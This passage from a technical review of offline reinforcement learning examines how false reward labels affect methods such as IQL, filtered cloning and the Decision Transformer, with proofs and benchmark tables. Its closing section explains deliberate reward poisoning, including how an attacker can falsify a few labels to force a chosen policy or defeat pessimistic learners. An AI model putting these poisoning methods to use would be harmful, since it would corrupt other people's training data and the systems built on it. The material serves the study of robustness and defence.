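where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. The resulting V(s) is called an expectile. At τ = 0.5 the loss is an ordinary squared error, and V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.7 the loss penalises an underestimate more heavily than an overestimate of the same size, so V(s) settles above the average. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V(s) approaches the value of the best recorded action as τ approaches 1. They used τ = 0.7 and β = 3 for the simulated running robots, and τ = 0.9 and β = 10 for mazes navigated by a four-legged robot.

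The choice of τ affects how much of an error on a rare action passes to earlier states. With inverted labels in the one-state dataset, action A appears to be worth 0 and action B 1. If this state were part of a longer task, Q-learning would pass the maximum, 1, back to the preceding states, while IQL would pass back 0.21 at τ = 0.7 and 0.5 at τ = 0.9. But IQL at τ = 0.7 would also value the state at only 0.21 if the labels were correct and B really were a rare but excellent action. Kostrikov and colleagues found that a high τ was crucial in the maze tasks, where good routes have to be stitched together from pieces of poor ones, but a high τ also passes more of a false reward back to earlier states.

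IQL updates its value estimates without using the learned policy. A false reward label can still produce a bad policy, but that policy does not choose the actions whose values enter the next targets, whereas it would in methods that train a policy and a critic together. Newer methods still estimate values this way. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), for example, guides policy learning with the expectile loss and the resulting advantages.

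### Filtered cloning

A cruder way to use rewards is to discard the worst data and clone the rest. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines percentile behaviour cloning, which ranks episodes by return and trains only on the top X% of time steps. People who fine-tune language models use the same idea when they keep only highly rated outputs.

Filtered cloning works well on data of mixed quality when the rewards are correct. In the comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues, cloning only the top 10% of the medium-replay hopper data gave a normalised score of 75.9, against 18.1 for cloning all of it. Summed over nine robot datasets, filtered cloning scored 666, plain cloning 467 and IQL 692. Filtering helped little on the medium hopper data (56.9 against 52.9), which come from a single policy. On six maze datasets, filtered cloning totalled only 134, against 378 for IQL, because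 few complete trajectories were good and filtering cannot join parts of different trajectories.

Ranking whole episodes gives some protection from random noise. Suppose 30% of the reward labels are random numbers between −30 and 30, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues. An expert hopper episode of 1,000 steps, with a true return of 3,234, would appear to return about 2,260, with a standard deviation of roughly 300. An episode that ends in a fall after 100 steps, with a true return of 200, would appear to return about 140, with a standard deviation of about 95. The filter would hardly ever rank the episode with the fall above the expert one.

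An attacker who can write arbitrarily large rewards has a much easier task, because one false label can get an entire trajectory selected. Xu and colleagues report that the medium-replay hopper dataset contains 402,000 records in 2,041 trajectories. By falsifying about 200 labels, or 0.05% of the records, the attacker could replace the whole top tenth with trajectories of their choice.

Chen and colleagues point out that one can find the best percentage of the data to keep only by running the resulting policies in the environment, so they treat the method as a diagnostic tool and not a realistic option. Someone without a trustworthy reward could not choose the percentage reliably even with unlimited trial runs.

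### Return-conditioned imitation

Chen and colleagues train the Decision Transformer on the whole dataset, without discarding any of it. For every step of a trajectory, they compute the return-to-go, the undiscounted sum of the rewards from that step to the end. They then train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each recorded action from the recent returns-to-go, states and actions. At test time the user supplies a target return, and the program reduces it by each reward it receives.

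A false label at one step changes the return-to-go at that step and at every earlier one. Take a trajectory of five steps with a true reward of 1 each, in which someone has recorded the fourth reward as 11:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| True return-to-go | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Recorded return-to-go | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 1 |

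Because there is no discounting, the error is as large at the first step as at the fourth. In a trajectory of 1,000 steps, a single false label at a random position corrupts about 500 returns-to-go. But the error stays in its own trajectory, whereas Q-learning would pass it on to any other trajectory that leads to the same state.

The error also causes problems during use. Suppose the user asks for a return of 15 because that value appears in the data. The robot receives the true reward of 1 at each step, so by the fifth step the remaining target is 11. In the corrupted trajectory, the return-to-go at that step was 1. The network must then choose an action for a combination of state and target that may be unlike any in its training data.

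Whether a false return leads a return-conditioned policy to a bad action depends on the return the user asks for. In the earlier example of a fork between two corridors, the reward at the end is 1 on the left and 0.8 on the right, but the label on the right is 1.3. A policy that learned from both routes would turn right if asked for 1.3 and left if asked for 1. A user who knows from other evidence what return is achievable can therefore avoid some of the harm by asking for that return instead of the highest one in the dataset.

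If every reward is zero, every return-to-go is zero too, and the Decision Transformer becomes cloning with a memory of recent steps. This may explain part of its stability when Li and colleagues replaced all the rewards. Xu and colleagues varied the network and its inputs to find the source of its robustness. The returns-to-go were important on the simulated robots, but on a set of kitchen tasks with sparse rewards they mattered less and a longer history helped more. Adding transformer layers helped on both. Some of the Decision Transformer's advantage over plain cloning on corrupted data therefore comes from memory and network size rather than from how it treats rewards.

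Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest return-to-go matters for predicting the action, and that giving a Decision Transformer the whole sequence can lower performance. Their version passes only the states and actions through the transformer and uses the latest return to guide the prediction. This might also help with false rewards. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is a single reward label, so a network that receives the whole sequence could overfit to individual labels. However, the latest return would still contain the errors of all later labels.

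### Why small weights do less harm than deletion

In the one-state dataset, keeping only the records labelled 1 gives the same policy as conditioning on label 1. Both choose A with a probability equal to A's share of the records labelled 1. The table gives the probability of choosing A for these and the other learners. The probabilities for the random flips use the expected labels.

| Learner | Clean | Random flips | 11 chosen flips | All inverted |
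|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Highest average label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted imitation, β = 3 | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.897 | 0.309 |
| Keep or condition on label 1 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.899 | 0 |

Under random flips, about 63 records of A and three of B have label 1, so A makes up 63/66 of the records with that label. After the chosen flips, 89 records of A and all 10 of B have label 1, so the filter removes almost nothing and the result is close to plain cloning.

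The two approaches differ most under full inversion. The filter then deletes all 90 records of A, leaving the policy no examples of A to imitate. Weighted imitation gives each record of B about 20 times the weight of a record of A, but A keeps a total weight of 90 against B's 201. The more often an action appears in the data, the larger the false difference in reward must be to make the policy favor another action. If the dataset had contained 99 records of A and one of B, weighted imitation would still have chosen A with probability 0.83 after inversion.

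Return conditioning also retains the evidence, but in a different form. After full inversion, a policy conditioned on a return of 0 would always choose A, and the information is lost only when the policy is conditioned on a return of 1.

Non-zero weights give less protection as the gaps in estimated value grow. If A appears worse than B by 5 instead of 1, its relative weight at β = 3 is about 0.0000003, so the method effectively deletes it. In long tasks, modest errors in the labels can produce such gaps because they accumulate over many steps. The benefit of soft weights therefore depends on keeping β times the spread of the advantages moderate, but this also limits how much the method can improve on the behaviour policy when the rewards are correct.

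### The robustness theorem for IQL

Yang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect weighted imitation to withstand corruption. Their theorem compares the policy that IQL learns from clean data, π̂, with the one it learns from corrupted data, π̃. With β = 1 and rewards of at most R in size, it states that

J(π̂) − J(π̃) ≤ [√(2M) R/(1 − γ)²] (√ε₁ + √ε₂) + [2R/(1 − γ)²] √(Mζ/N).

As before, J is the expected true return and N is the number of records. ε₁ and ε₂ measure the network's error in fitting the weighted policy on the clean and the corrupted data, and they normally shrink as the dataset grows. The coverage number M is the largest ratio of how often the weighted policies visit a state-action pair to how often the data contain it. The total corruption ζ is twice the sum of the reward errors if only the rewards are wrong. Errors in states and actions contribute to ζ through a logarithm.

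The proof has four steps:

1. Define the ideal weighted policies on the clean and the corrupted data, and split the difference in return into two imitation errors and the gap between these ideal policies.
2. Bound that gap by R/(1 − γ)² times the average distance between the ideal policies' action probabilities, over the states that the corrupted one visits.
3. Use Pinsker's inequality to bound the distance by the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Then use coverage to replace the visited states with the recorded ones, at the cost of a factor M.
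4. Bound the divergence record by record. A reward error of size ζᵢ changes the weight exp(βA) by a factor of at most exp(βζᵢ), and it changes the normalising constant by at most the same factor. The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies is therefore at most 2βζᵢ.

Summing the last bound and dividing by N gives the term of order √(ζ/N). Step 4 corresponds to the one-state example, where a bounded error in the labels could only multiply the odds by a bounded factor.

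The theorem's most important limitation is that Yang and colleagues assume the learner already has the optimal value function V*, computed with the true rewards. A false label then affects only the weight of its own record. IQL has to learn its values from the corrupted labels, so a false reward can also change the weights of other records. The theorem leaves out this effect, which is the main way a false reward spreads. At the fork between the corridors, with equal numbers of records for each turn and β = 3, a learner with the correct V* would take the better left route 63% of the time, while IQL would turn right 69% of the time.

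This omission can be large. If reward labels are wrong by at most 0.01 and V* is known, the odds between two actions change by a factor of at most exp(0.06), or about 1.06, at β = 3. If the learner also has to estimate the values, errors of 0.01 at every step can add up to an error of 1 in each Q-value at γ = 0.99, and the odds can then change by a factor of exp(6), or about 400.

Yang and colleagues defend the assumption by extending their result on Huber regression to show that, with unlimited data, the learned values approach the optimal ones as τ approaches 1. The defence therefore also requires errors that average zero, so it does not cover inverted rewards or badly designed reward formulas.

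The theorem also bounds degradation, not the shortfall from the best policy. At β = 0 there would be no degradation, but the policy would only clone the data. Step 4 makes the corruption term grow with √β, so the bound is tightest for the policies that improve least on the data. The choice of β = 1 is mild compared with the β = 3 used in the experiments. In the one-state dataset, full inversion lowers the score from 0.961 to 0.768 at β = 1, and from 0.994 to 0.309 at β = 3.

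The corruption term approaches zero only if the total corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. At a constant corruption rate, adding records does not reduce ζ/N, which is roughly 9 in the tests with random rewards. The constants are also large. With M = 1, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the term falls below 100, the highest possible return, only if the reward errors in a million records add up to less than 12.5.

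Yang and colleagues note that when a fraction ε of the records is corrupt, their bound grows as √ε, which matches the result of Zhang and colleagues for incomplete coverage. They add that their own result allows every record to be slightly wrong and needs no robust regression. But the two results are not equivalent, because Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has to estimate its values from the corrupted data, and their guarantee compares its policy with any policy that the data cover.

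### What the ablation isolates

Most of the experimental evidence for weighted imitation comes from one ablation, a test that removes or replaces parts of a method to see which matter. Yang and colleagues trained four versions of IQL on hopper and walker2d data after corrupting 10% of the states, actions, rewards and next states. The versions were standard IQL with τ = 0.7, IQL with τ = 0.5, IQL without a separate V, and a version that kept the expectile values but replaced weighted imitation with a Q-gradient. The Q-gradient adjusts the policy directly towards the action with the highest Q-value.

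Standard IQL did best. Both versions that changed the value step but kept weighted imitation did worse. The version with the Q-gradient scored nearly zero, far below plain cloning. Yang and colleagues conclude that the supervised policy step is the key to IQL's robustness and that expectile regression only improves its performance.

The result fits the theory, but replacing weighted imitation with an unrestricted Q-gradient also removes everything that keeps the policy near the data. This exposes the policy to extrapolation error, which can ruin it even when all the labels are correct. A fairer comparison would use a Q-gradient with an imitation penalty, a combination that *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes as an alternative way to obtain a policy from IQL's values. The ablation also mixed four types of corruption, so it cannot show how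 much weighted imitation helps when only the rewards are wrong.

Other, indirect evidence supports the same conclusion. TD3+BC failed on expert halfcheetah data with constant rewards, even though it combines a Q-gradient with an imitation penalty. With those rewards, IQL's correct advantages would all be zero, so its policy step would reduce to cloning the expert. However, in Li and colleagues' tests on medium-expert halfcheetah data, inverting the rewards cut IQL's score by more than half. Weighted imitation copes well with reward labels that carry little information but much less well with ones that are consistently wrong.

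*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) cites Yang and colleagues for the claim that IQL-style methods are more robust than others. It also repeats their caveat that IQL remains sensitive to corrupted next states.

The form of the policy also matters. Yang and colleagues found that IQL generally did better under mixed corruption with a deterministic policy than with the Gaussian policy of the original code. A deterministic policy minimises a weighted squared distance to the recorded actions, so if it is flexible enough, it outputs their weighted mean. If A meant steering 10 degrees right and B 10 degrees left, the policy would steer 9.9 degrees right on clean data and 3.8 degrees left after full inversion, an angle no demonstrator used. With continuous actions, false weights can therefore produce a blend of recorded actions that may be worse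 than any of them.

### Robust Decision Transformer

Xu and colleagues instead start from the Decision Transformer, which does not learn a Q-function. Their Robust Decision Transformer predicts rewards as well as actions and makes three further changes.

The first change is embedding dropout. The network converts each return-to-go, state and action into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, the method sets a random 10% or 20% of these numbers to zero so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. An earlier method, DeFog, hides whole elements of the trajectory. This worked less well in a test with corrupted states, which Xu and colleagues attribute to removing too much information from trajectories that were already corrupted. Embedding dropout rates of 50% or more could also lower performance.

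The second change gives less weight to labels that the network predicts badly. If the prediction error for an action or reward is d, its weight in the loss is

exp(−kd²),

where k is a setting. At k = 1, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives 0.02. These weights serve a different purpose from those in IQL. IQL favours actions with high estimated value, whereas the Robust Decision Transformer favours records that resemble what the network has learned from the others. Xu and colleagues tuned k for each group of tasks and type of corruption, and their values ranged from 0 to 30.

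The third change repairs the dataset. During training, the method tracks the mean and standard deviation of the prediction errors. Halfway through, it begins permanently replacing labels whose errors are far above the mean with the network's own predictions. The delay is necessary because an untrained network makes large errors on correct labels too. After correcting a reward, the method recalculates the returns-to-go, which removes the error from every earlier step of the trajectory. When Xu and colleagues corrupted actions, 80% to 90% of the labels it flagged at the halfway point were truly corrupt.

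An idealised version on the one-state dataset would replace every label with the most common label for its action. After random flips, this would usually restore the clean data, and a policy conditioned on label 1 would always choose A. After the 11 chosen flips, it would repair the one false label of A but leave all 10 false labels of B, and the policy would choose A with probability 0.9. After full inversion, it would change nothing, because all labels for the same action would agree and the network would accurately predict the inverted labels. Like the Huber loss in Robust IQL, the method can only detect errors that are inconsistent with the rest of the data.

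It may also treat unusual behaviour as corruption. In a dataset of mostly mediocre driving, a rare and excellent manoeuvre is hard to predict. The network can learn to associate the manoeuvre with a high return if its return-to-go is correct, but if a false reward has made that value too low, the method may treat the manoeuvre as an error and reduce its weight or overwrite it.

In the ablations, predicting rewards helped when states or actions were corrupted, but on its own it lowered performance when rewards were corrupted, because the network learned to predict false labels. Weighting by prediction error appeared to contribute the most overall, particularly with corrupted rewards. Combining all three changes worked better than any one alone. The method clearly outperformed Robust IQL on small datasets, but the two performed almost equally well on the full robot datasets with corrupted rewards.

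Xu and colleagues corrected rewards only when they had corrupted the rewards, and actions only when they had corrupted the actions. A user with an unfamiliar dataset would first have to find out which part is unreliable. The method never corrects states, because predicting them lowered performance on several tasks.

Repairing corrupted records may be especially useful for models that learn from sequences. *ADG*, which repairs records with a diffusion model, was about as effective as perfect removal of the noisy records for methods that learn from separate transitions, and significantly better for sequence models. Deleting a record removes only one example for a transition-based method, but it also leaves a gap in the history that a sequence model reads. *ADG*'s tests did not corrupt rewards alone, so the size of this advantage for false rewards is unknown.

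## Measured comparisons on corrupted benchmark datasets

Two benchmark studies measured how much corrupted rewards reduced the performance of each kind of learner. Yang and colleagues (2023) trained on full D4RL datasets, and Xu and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests, mostly on much smaller datasets. Behaviour cloning (BC) did badly in the first study and fairly well in the second. The reward corruption was the same in both, so most of that difference comes from the amount and quality of the data.

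### Random rewards on medium-replay data

In the main reward test, Yang and colleagues replaced 30% of the rewards in the medium-replay data with random numbers between −30 and 30. They trained each method for three million steps with four random seeds and tested every policy in a simulator over 10 episodes. The table gives the normalised true scores.

| Method | halfcheetah | walker2d | hopper | Mean |
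|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | 38.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 15.2 |
| MSG | 17.5 | 18.4 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| MSG with uncertainty weights | 39.9 | 65.9 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| CQL | 32.6 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 57.6 |
| IQL | 42.3 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 39.2 | 65.5 | 78.0 | 60.9 |
| Robust IQL | 43.6 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 70.5 |

BC has the same scores and standard deviations in the tests with corrupted rewards and those with corrupted next states, because it uses neither. These are in effect its scores on clean data. The small degradation that the study reports for BC comes entirely from the tests with corrupted states and actions.

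BC degrades less than any other method, but IQL has a higher true score than BC on all three robots. The gap is 6.5 points on halfcheetah and about 50 on each of the other two. IQL's results on hopper vary a lot between seeds, but their standard deviation of 18.8 is too small to explain a gap of about 50 points. Tuning does not explain the gap either, because IQL used the same β and τ in every test.

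However, two methods that use the rewards, EDAC and MSG, have lower means than BC. Both train a policy against a pessimistic estimate from many Q-functions. EDAC's results depended on what was corrupted. On hopper, it scored 100.8 with random errors in the actions, the best result of any method in that test, but 2.6 with random rewards. Yang and colleagues found that both methods already performed badly on walker2d when only 10% of the rewards were false. Giving less weight to uncertain records, as Ye and colleagues proposed, raised MSG's mean from 20.3 to 55.6.

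### How severe each test is

The study's second reward test multiplies the reward by −e in a random fraction c of the records, where e is the scale of the corruption. If the true reward of an action is r, its average label becomes

(1 − c)r + c(−er) = (1 − c(1 + e))r.

With 30% of the labels inverted, the average label is 0.4r at scale 1 and 0.1r at scale 2. It would turn negative only above a scale of about 2.3, which is larger than Yang and colleagues used. In the random test, the false labels average zero, so the average label is 0.7r regardless of their range. The better action still has the higher average label in all of these tests, so they measure how well a learner handles a weak and noisy signal rather than a consistently wrong one.

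The table's "records needed" column shows how noisy the signal is for an action with a true reward of 3, roughly what the hopper expert earns per step. It gives the number of labels that must be averaged before the standard error falls to a tenth of the average, calculated as 100 times the variance of the labels divided by the square of their average. This is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a neural network pools information from similar states.

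| Corruption of 30% of labels | Average label | Standard deviation | Records needed | IQL, walker2d | IQL, hopper | Robust IQL, walker2d | Robust IQL, hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inverted, scale 1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 525 | 73.5 | 57.3 | 85.0 | 65.8 |
| random, −30 to 30 | 2.1 | 9.6 | about 2,100 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| random, −60 to 60 | 2.1 | 19.0 | about 8,200 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
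| inverted, scale 2 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 18,900 | 22.9 | 24.7 | 81.1 | 35.5 |

On walker2d, IQL's scores follow the order the calculation predicts. On hopper, the first row is out of order, but the last row again has by far the lowest score. Doubling the range of the random rewards lowers IQL's score by eight or nine points. Doubling the scale of the inversion lowers it from 73.5 to 22.9 on walker2d and from 57.3 to 24.7 on hopper, only a little above BC's 16.0 and 19.5.

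IQL may perform so similarly to BC because its weights depend on the size of the advantages. If the advantages shrink to a tenth along with the average labels, a β of 3 has the effect of a β of 0.3, and the method does little more than clone the data. But this can't fully explain the result, because SQL, another form of weighted imitation, scored about zero on both robots in the same test.

Robust IQL's result on walker2d is consistent with how the Huber loss should behave. If 70% of an action's labels are 3 and the rest are −6, least squares fits 0.3, while the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 fits 2.57. Yang and colleagues also tested Robust IQL with parts removed, corrupting one element of the data at a time. The Huber loss helped more against false rewards and next states, while using a quantile of several Q-functions helped more against false states and actions. But Robust IQL fell to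 35.5 on hopper at scale 2, and this calculation doesn't explain why it did so much worse there than on walker2d.

The study concludes that adversarial corruption, which includes inversion, is harder than random corruption, and this holds for the four elements taken together. But when only rewards were corrupted, at scale 1, EDAC, MSG and SQL all had higher mean scores with inverted labels than with random ones (39.6 versus 15.2 for EDAC). CQL's mean was lower with inverted labels, mainly because it scored −1.7 on halfcheetah.

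### Better demonstrations and sparser rewards

As expected, ignoring rewards hurt behaviour cloning (BC) less on the medium-expert datasets, where the recorded behaviour is better, than on the medium-replay datasets. With random rewards in 30% of the medium-expert records, BC scored 59.9 on halfcheetah, 97.9 on walker2d and 52.4 on hopper, against 93.4, 110.7 and 78.6 for IQL. IQL's average lead was 24 points, compared with 35 on the medium-replay data, and its lead on walker2d was 13 points, compared with 49. EDAC and MSG scored below BC on all three robots.

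Robust IQL added little to IQL on this data except on hopper, where it scored 91.4. The standard deviation was above 25 for both methods there, so even that difference is uncertain.

The maze tasks are the opposite case. A simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal, and only reaching it earns a reward. Yang and colleagues replaced 20% of the rewards in four medium and large mazes. BC scored 0 in every maze, again the same as on clean data, so its immunity to false rewards did not help. The Decision Transformer, EDAC and CQL also scored 0. IQL averaged 5.6 and Robust IQL 33.0.

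False rewards harmed IQL far more here than false actions did; with false actions, it averaged 49. A likely reason is that the true rewards are sparse. Most correct rewards in a maze are identical, so a large positive reward in an ordinary corridor looks like a goal, whereas nearly every correct reward for the running robots indicates how well the robot is doing.

### Small datasets

Xu and colleagues kept the 30% corruption rate and the range of −30 to 30 but shrank most of the datasets. For the three robots, they used a tenth of the medium-replay trajectories, which left between 20,000 and 33,000 records each. For a simulated hand that opens a door, hammers a nail and moves a ball, they used a hundredth of the expert data, or 50 trajectories (10,000 records) per task. They left three kitchen datasets whole, the smallest of which has 3,680 records. The table averages the three tasks in each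 group.

| Method | Robots | Kitchen | Hand | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 10.6 | 36.3 | 69.7 | 38.9 |
| CQL | 11.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 3.8 |
| MSG with uncertainty weights | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Robust IQL | 18.6 | 46.3 | 39.1 | 34.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 24.2 | 44.6 | 83.8 | 50.9 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 31.5 | 54.9 | 104.1 | 63.5 |

On average, plain behavioral cloning (BC) outscores both of the value-based methods built for corrupted data. Robust IQL averages lower than BC only because of the hand tasks. It leads BC by 8 points on the robot tasks and 10 on the kitchen tasks, but trails by 31 on the hand tasks, where an expert supplied the data and BC had little to gain from rewards. BC's average lead also depends on the kind of corruption. With inverted rewards, Robust IQL averaged 39.2 and BC 38.9.

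Robust IQL sometimes performs well with small amounts of expert data. In another test, which used 2% of the robots' expert data and random rewards, it scored 89.5 on hopper, compared with 67.3 for the Robust Decision Transformer, but only 2.7 on halfcheetah. That test did not include BC.

CQL's near-zero scores are poor evidence about the effect of corrupted rewards. On the hand tasks, CQL scored between −0.3 and 0.2 whether the states, actions or rewards were corrupted, which suggests that it would also have failed on 10,000 clean records. The tables don't include scores on clean data to check this.

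The study's summary of its inverted-reward tests gives the wrong mean for MSG with uncertainty weights. It lists −0.1, but the three group scores beside it (15.2, 9.7 and 0.0) average 8.3, and the detailed table gives 4.4, which matches its nine individual scores. The misprint puts the method below CQL, whose mean was 4.3, while the other two figures put it above CQL, but all three are far below BC's score.

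The effect of dataset size is clearest in the robot tasks, because Xu and colleagues also ran them on the full medium-replay data with the same random rewards.

| Method | Full data | A tenth of the trajectories | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 28.7 | 10.6 | 63% |
| CQL | 37.2 | 11.1 | 70% |
| MSG with uncertainty weights | 51.3 | 9.4 | 82% |
| Robust IQL | 60.4 | 18.6 | 69% |
| Decision Transformer | 52.3 | 24.2 | 54% |
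| Robust Decision Transformer | 59.0 | 31.5 | 47% |

BC doesn't use rewards, and it loses nearly two thirds of its score because it has fewer actions to copy. The value-based methods lose somewhat more. They have the same shortage of actions, and with a tenth as many reward labels, the random errors in an average are about three times as large. Robust IQL's lead over BC falls from 32 points to 8, and MSG with uncertainty weights drops from well above BC to slightly below it.

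Xu and colleagues gave Robust IQL's policy the same transformer as the Decision Transformer. Its scores rose considerably, especially on the hand tasks, but did not surpass those of the Robust Decision Transformer. The same change did not improve MSG with uncertainty weights.

The full-data runs also repeat the first study's main reward test, but the scores differ. Robust IQL averaged 70.5 in the first study and 60.4 in the second, and CQL averaged 57.6 and 37.2. Xu and colleagues trained these methods for one million steps instead of three million, and suggest that Robust IQL had not finished learning. BC averaged 23.8 and 28.7. Because BC ignores rewards, false rewards cannot have caused that five-point difference, so it gives an idea of how much seeds, code and training time affect the scores. The full-data gap between Robust IQL (60.4) and the Robust Decision Transformer (59.0) is smaller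 than that, and too small to show which method is better.

### Errors and choices outside the tests

Both studies corrupt records at random, so good and bad behaviour receive about the same share of false rewards. A badly designed reward formula can instead consistently favour particular actions. Suppose the best action has a true reward of 3 and another has a true reward of 2. Reversing the sign of a random 30% of the rewards leaves averages of 1.2 and 0.8, which are still in the right order. A formula that wrongly adds 2 to the second action's reward gives averages of 3 and 4, which reverses the order even if that action makes up only 1% of the dataset. The good scores of IQL and Robust IQL in these tests therefore give no reason to expect either method to do well with a mistaken reward formula.

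The data come from simulators, and the experimenters added the errors. Xu and colleagues also tested a trading simulator and one that manages electricity storage, both from a benchmark meant to be closer to practice. With random rewards, the Robust Decision Transformer earned the highest return in both. Robust IQL came second in trading and last of four in electricity. They left BC out of this comparison. The errors were still artificial, whereas people who grade behaviour probably make mistakes that depend on what they are grading. Such mistakes would resemble those of a bad formula more than random noise.

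Tuning favours the specialised methods. Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of settings for Robust IQL and chose separately for each robot and each kind of corruption. On hopper, they set the Huber threshold to 1 for random rewards and 0.1 for inverted ones. Someone with a suspect dataset could not tune this way, because they would know neither the kind of error nor the true rewards. Xu and colleagues tuned less finely, choosing settings once for each group of tasks and kind of corruption. BC has no settings that depend on how the rewards are wrong. For someone who cannot tune to the corruption, the comparison between BC and ordinary IQL is the fairer guide, and IQL still does much better than BC on full medium-replay data.

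### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work has tested more methods, but mostly on other kinds of corruption. *ADG*, from May 2025, tests CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer and uses both full and reduced robot datasets, but it never corrupts only the rewards.

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, from November 2025, provides a partial check on Robust IQL, again with rewards corrupted only as part of a mixture. Robust IQL had no visible benefit under random mixed corruption, averaging 34.4 over the three robots compared with 34.2 for ordinary IQL. Under adversarial mixed corruption, Robust IQL averaged 33.2 and ordinary IQL 13.8, with most of the gap coming from hopper. Each test used three seeds, and none included BC. The results are enough to cast doubt on how general Robust IQL's advantage is, but they do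 not change the reward-only results.

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (September 2025) uses the same four kinds of corruption as the 2023 study, but the learner then collects new data. The corruption may be in the original dataset or in the new data. If only the original rewards are false, the learner can discover this by acting, so the scores do not measure the same thing as those in the 2023 study.

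The 2025 retest by Sestini and colleagues corrupted only the rewards, and BC outperformed TD3+BC. But the retest replaced every reward label, leaving no true signal to recover, whereas 70% of the labels in the two benchmark studies are correct.

*Drift Q-Learning*, from June 2026, corrupts only actions, but its results on uncorrupted data show how far BC falls behind on newer and harder tasks. Averaged over 50 tasks from the OGBench benchmark, BC scored 3, IQL 23 and the paper's own method 54. IQL would have to lose about 87% of its clean score to drop to BC's level, and the new method about 94%. The paper does not measure how much false rewards would lower either method's score.

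## Deliberate reward poisoning

The benchmark experiments falsified rewards at random, which affected good and bad behaviour about equally. An attacker can do more harm with fewer changes by concentrating them. Suppose a dataset contains two routes of 100 steps each. The good route earns 1 per step and returns 100 without discounting, and the poor one earns 0.6 per step and returns 60. Flipping the sign of a random 30% of the rewards changes about 60 of them and lowers the returns to 40 and 24 on average, so the good route still looks better. An attacker who flips only 21 rewards, all on the good route, lowers its apparent return to 58 and puts the poor route ahead. The absolute changes to the rewards total about 96 in the random case and 42 in the attack.

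An attacker who chooses the corruption can lower the better policy's apparent return and raise a worse policy's. The worse policy appears better once these two changes add up to more than the true gap between their returns.

### Forcing a chosen policy

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who wants the learner to adopt a particular target policy. The learner estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for every state-action pair, then computes the best policy from these estimates. The attacker knows this method, can change only the rewards, and looks for the smallest change that makes the target policy the best by a margin ε.

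Ma and colleagues prove that such a change always exists, whatever the target. Their proof starts from a Q-function that ranks the target's actions first, with a value of ε for those actions and 0 for all others. Exactly one reward function produces any given Q-function:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected value of max Q(s′, a′).

The reward here is (1 − γ)ε for the target policy's actions and −γε for all other actions, so a learner that receives these rewards must choose the target policy.

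They also bound the cost. In each state, compare the target's action with the best alternative on clean data, and let Δ be the largest shortfall plus ε. With N records in total and n for the rarest pair, the smallest sufficient total change to the labels lies between

½(1 − γ)Δn and ½(1 + γ)ΔN.

In the one-state dataset, with 90 records of the good action A and 10 of the bad action B, γ is 0 and Δ is just over 1, so the bounds for making B look best are about 5 and 50. The true minimum is just over 10, reached by changing only B's labels. Ma and colleagues set no limit on individual labels, so changing a single record is enough. Raising one of B's labels from 0 to 11 brings B's average to 1.1.

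The changes were also small in the experiments. In a grid world, the attack sent the learner along a different path by making a change of length 2.64 to a reward vector of length 21.61 (both Euclidean norms). In a simulated vehicle task with 400 records, a change of length 0.73 to a vector of length 112.94 made the vehicle stop close to the attacker's destination instead of the correct one.

These results assume that the data contain every state-action pair and that the learner considers every policy. A pessimistic learner considers only policies that the data support, so an attacker who changes only rewards cannot make it adopt a policy worse than the worst of these.

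### Poisoning without knowledge of the learner

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) presents the policy contrast attack, which is designed for pessimistic learners. The attacker has the whole dataset but does not know which algorithm the learner will use. The only assumption is that the learner finds nearly the best supported policy according to the labels. The attack makes good supported policies look bad and a bad one look good. Doing only one of the two worked much less well in the paper's tests.

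They capped the attack's largest change to a single label and its total change at the levels needed to randomly invert 30% of the rewards. They also adapted two attacks from online learning, random policy promotion and random policy inversion, which start from arbitrary policies rather than supported ones. The table gives true scores, averaged over five seeds. Its last column adds scores for behaviour cloning (BC) from the tests by Li and colleagues.

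| Dataset and learner | Clean | Policy contrast | Random inversion, 30% | Random policy promotion | Random policy inversion | Full inversion | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 13.1 | 67.9 |
| hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 97.4 | 16.9 | 53.6 |
| halfcheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 1.1 | 35.9 |
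| walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 73.1 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 80.1 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
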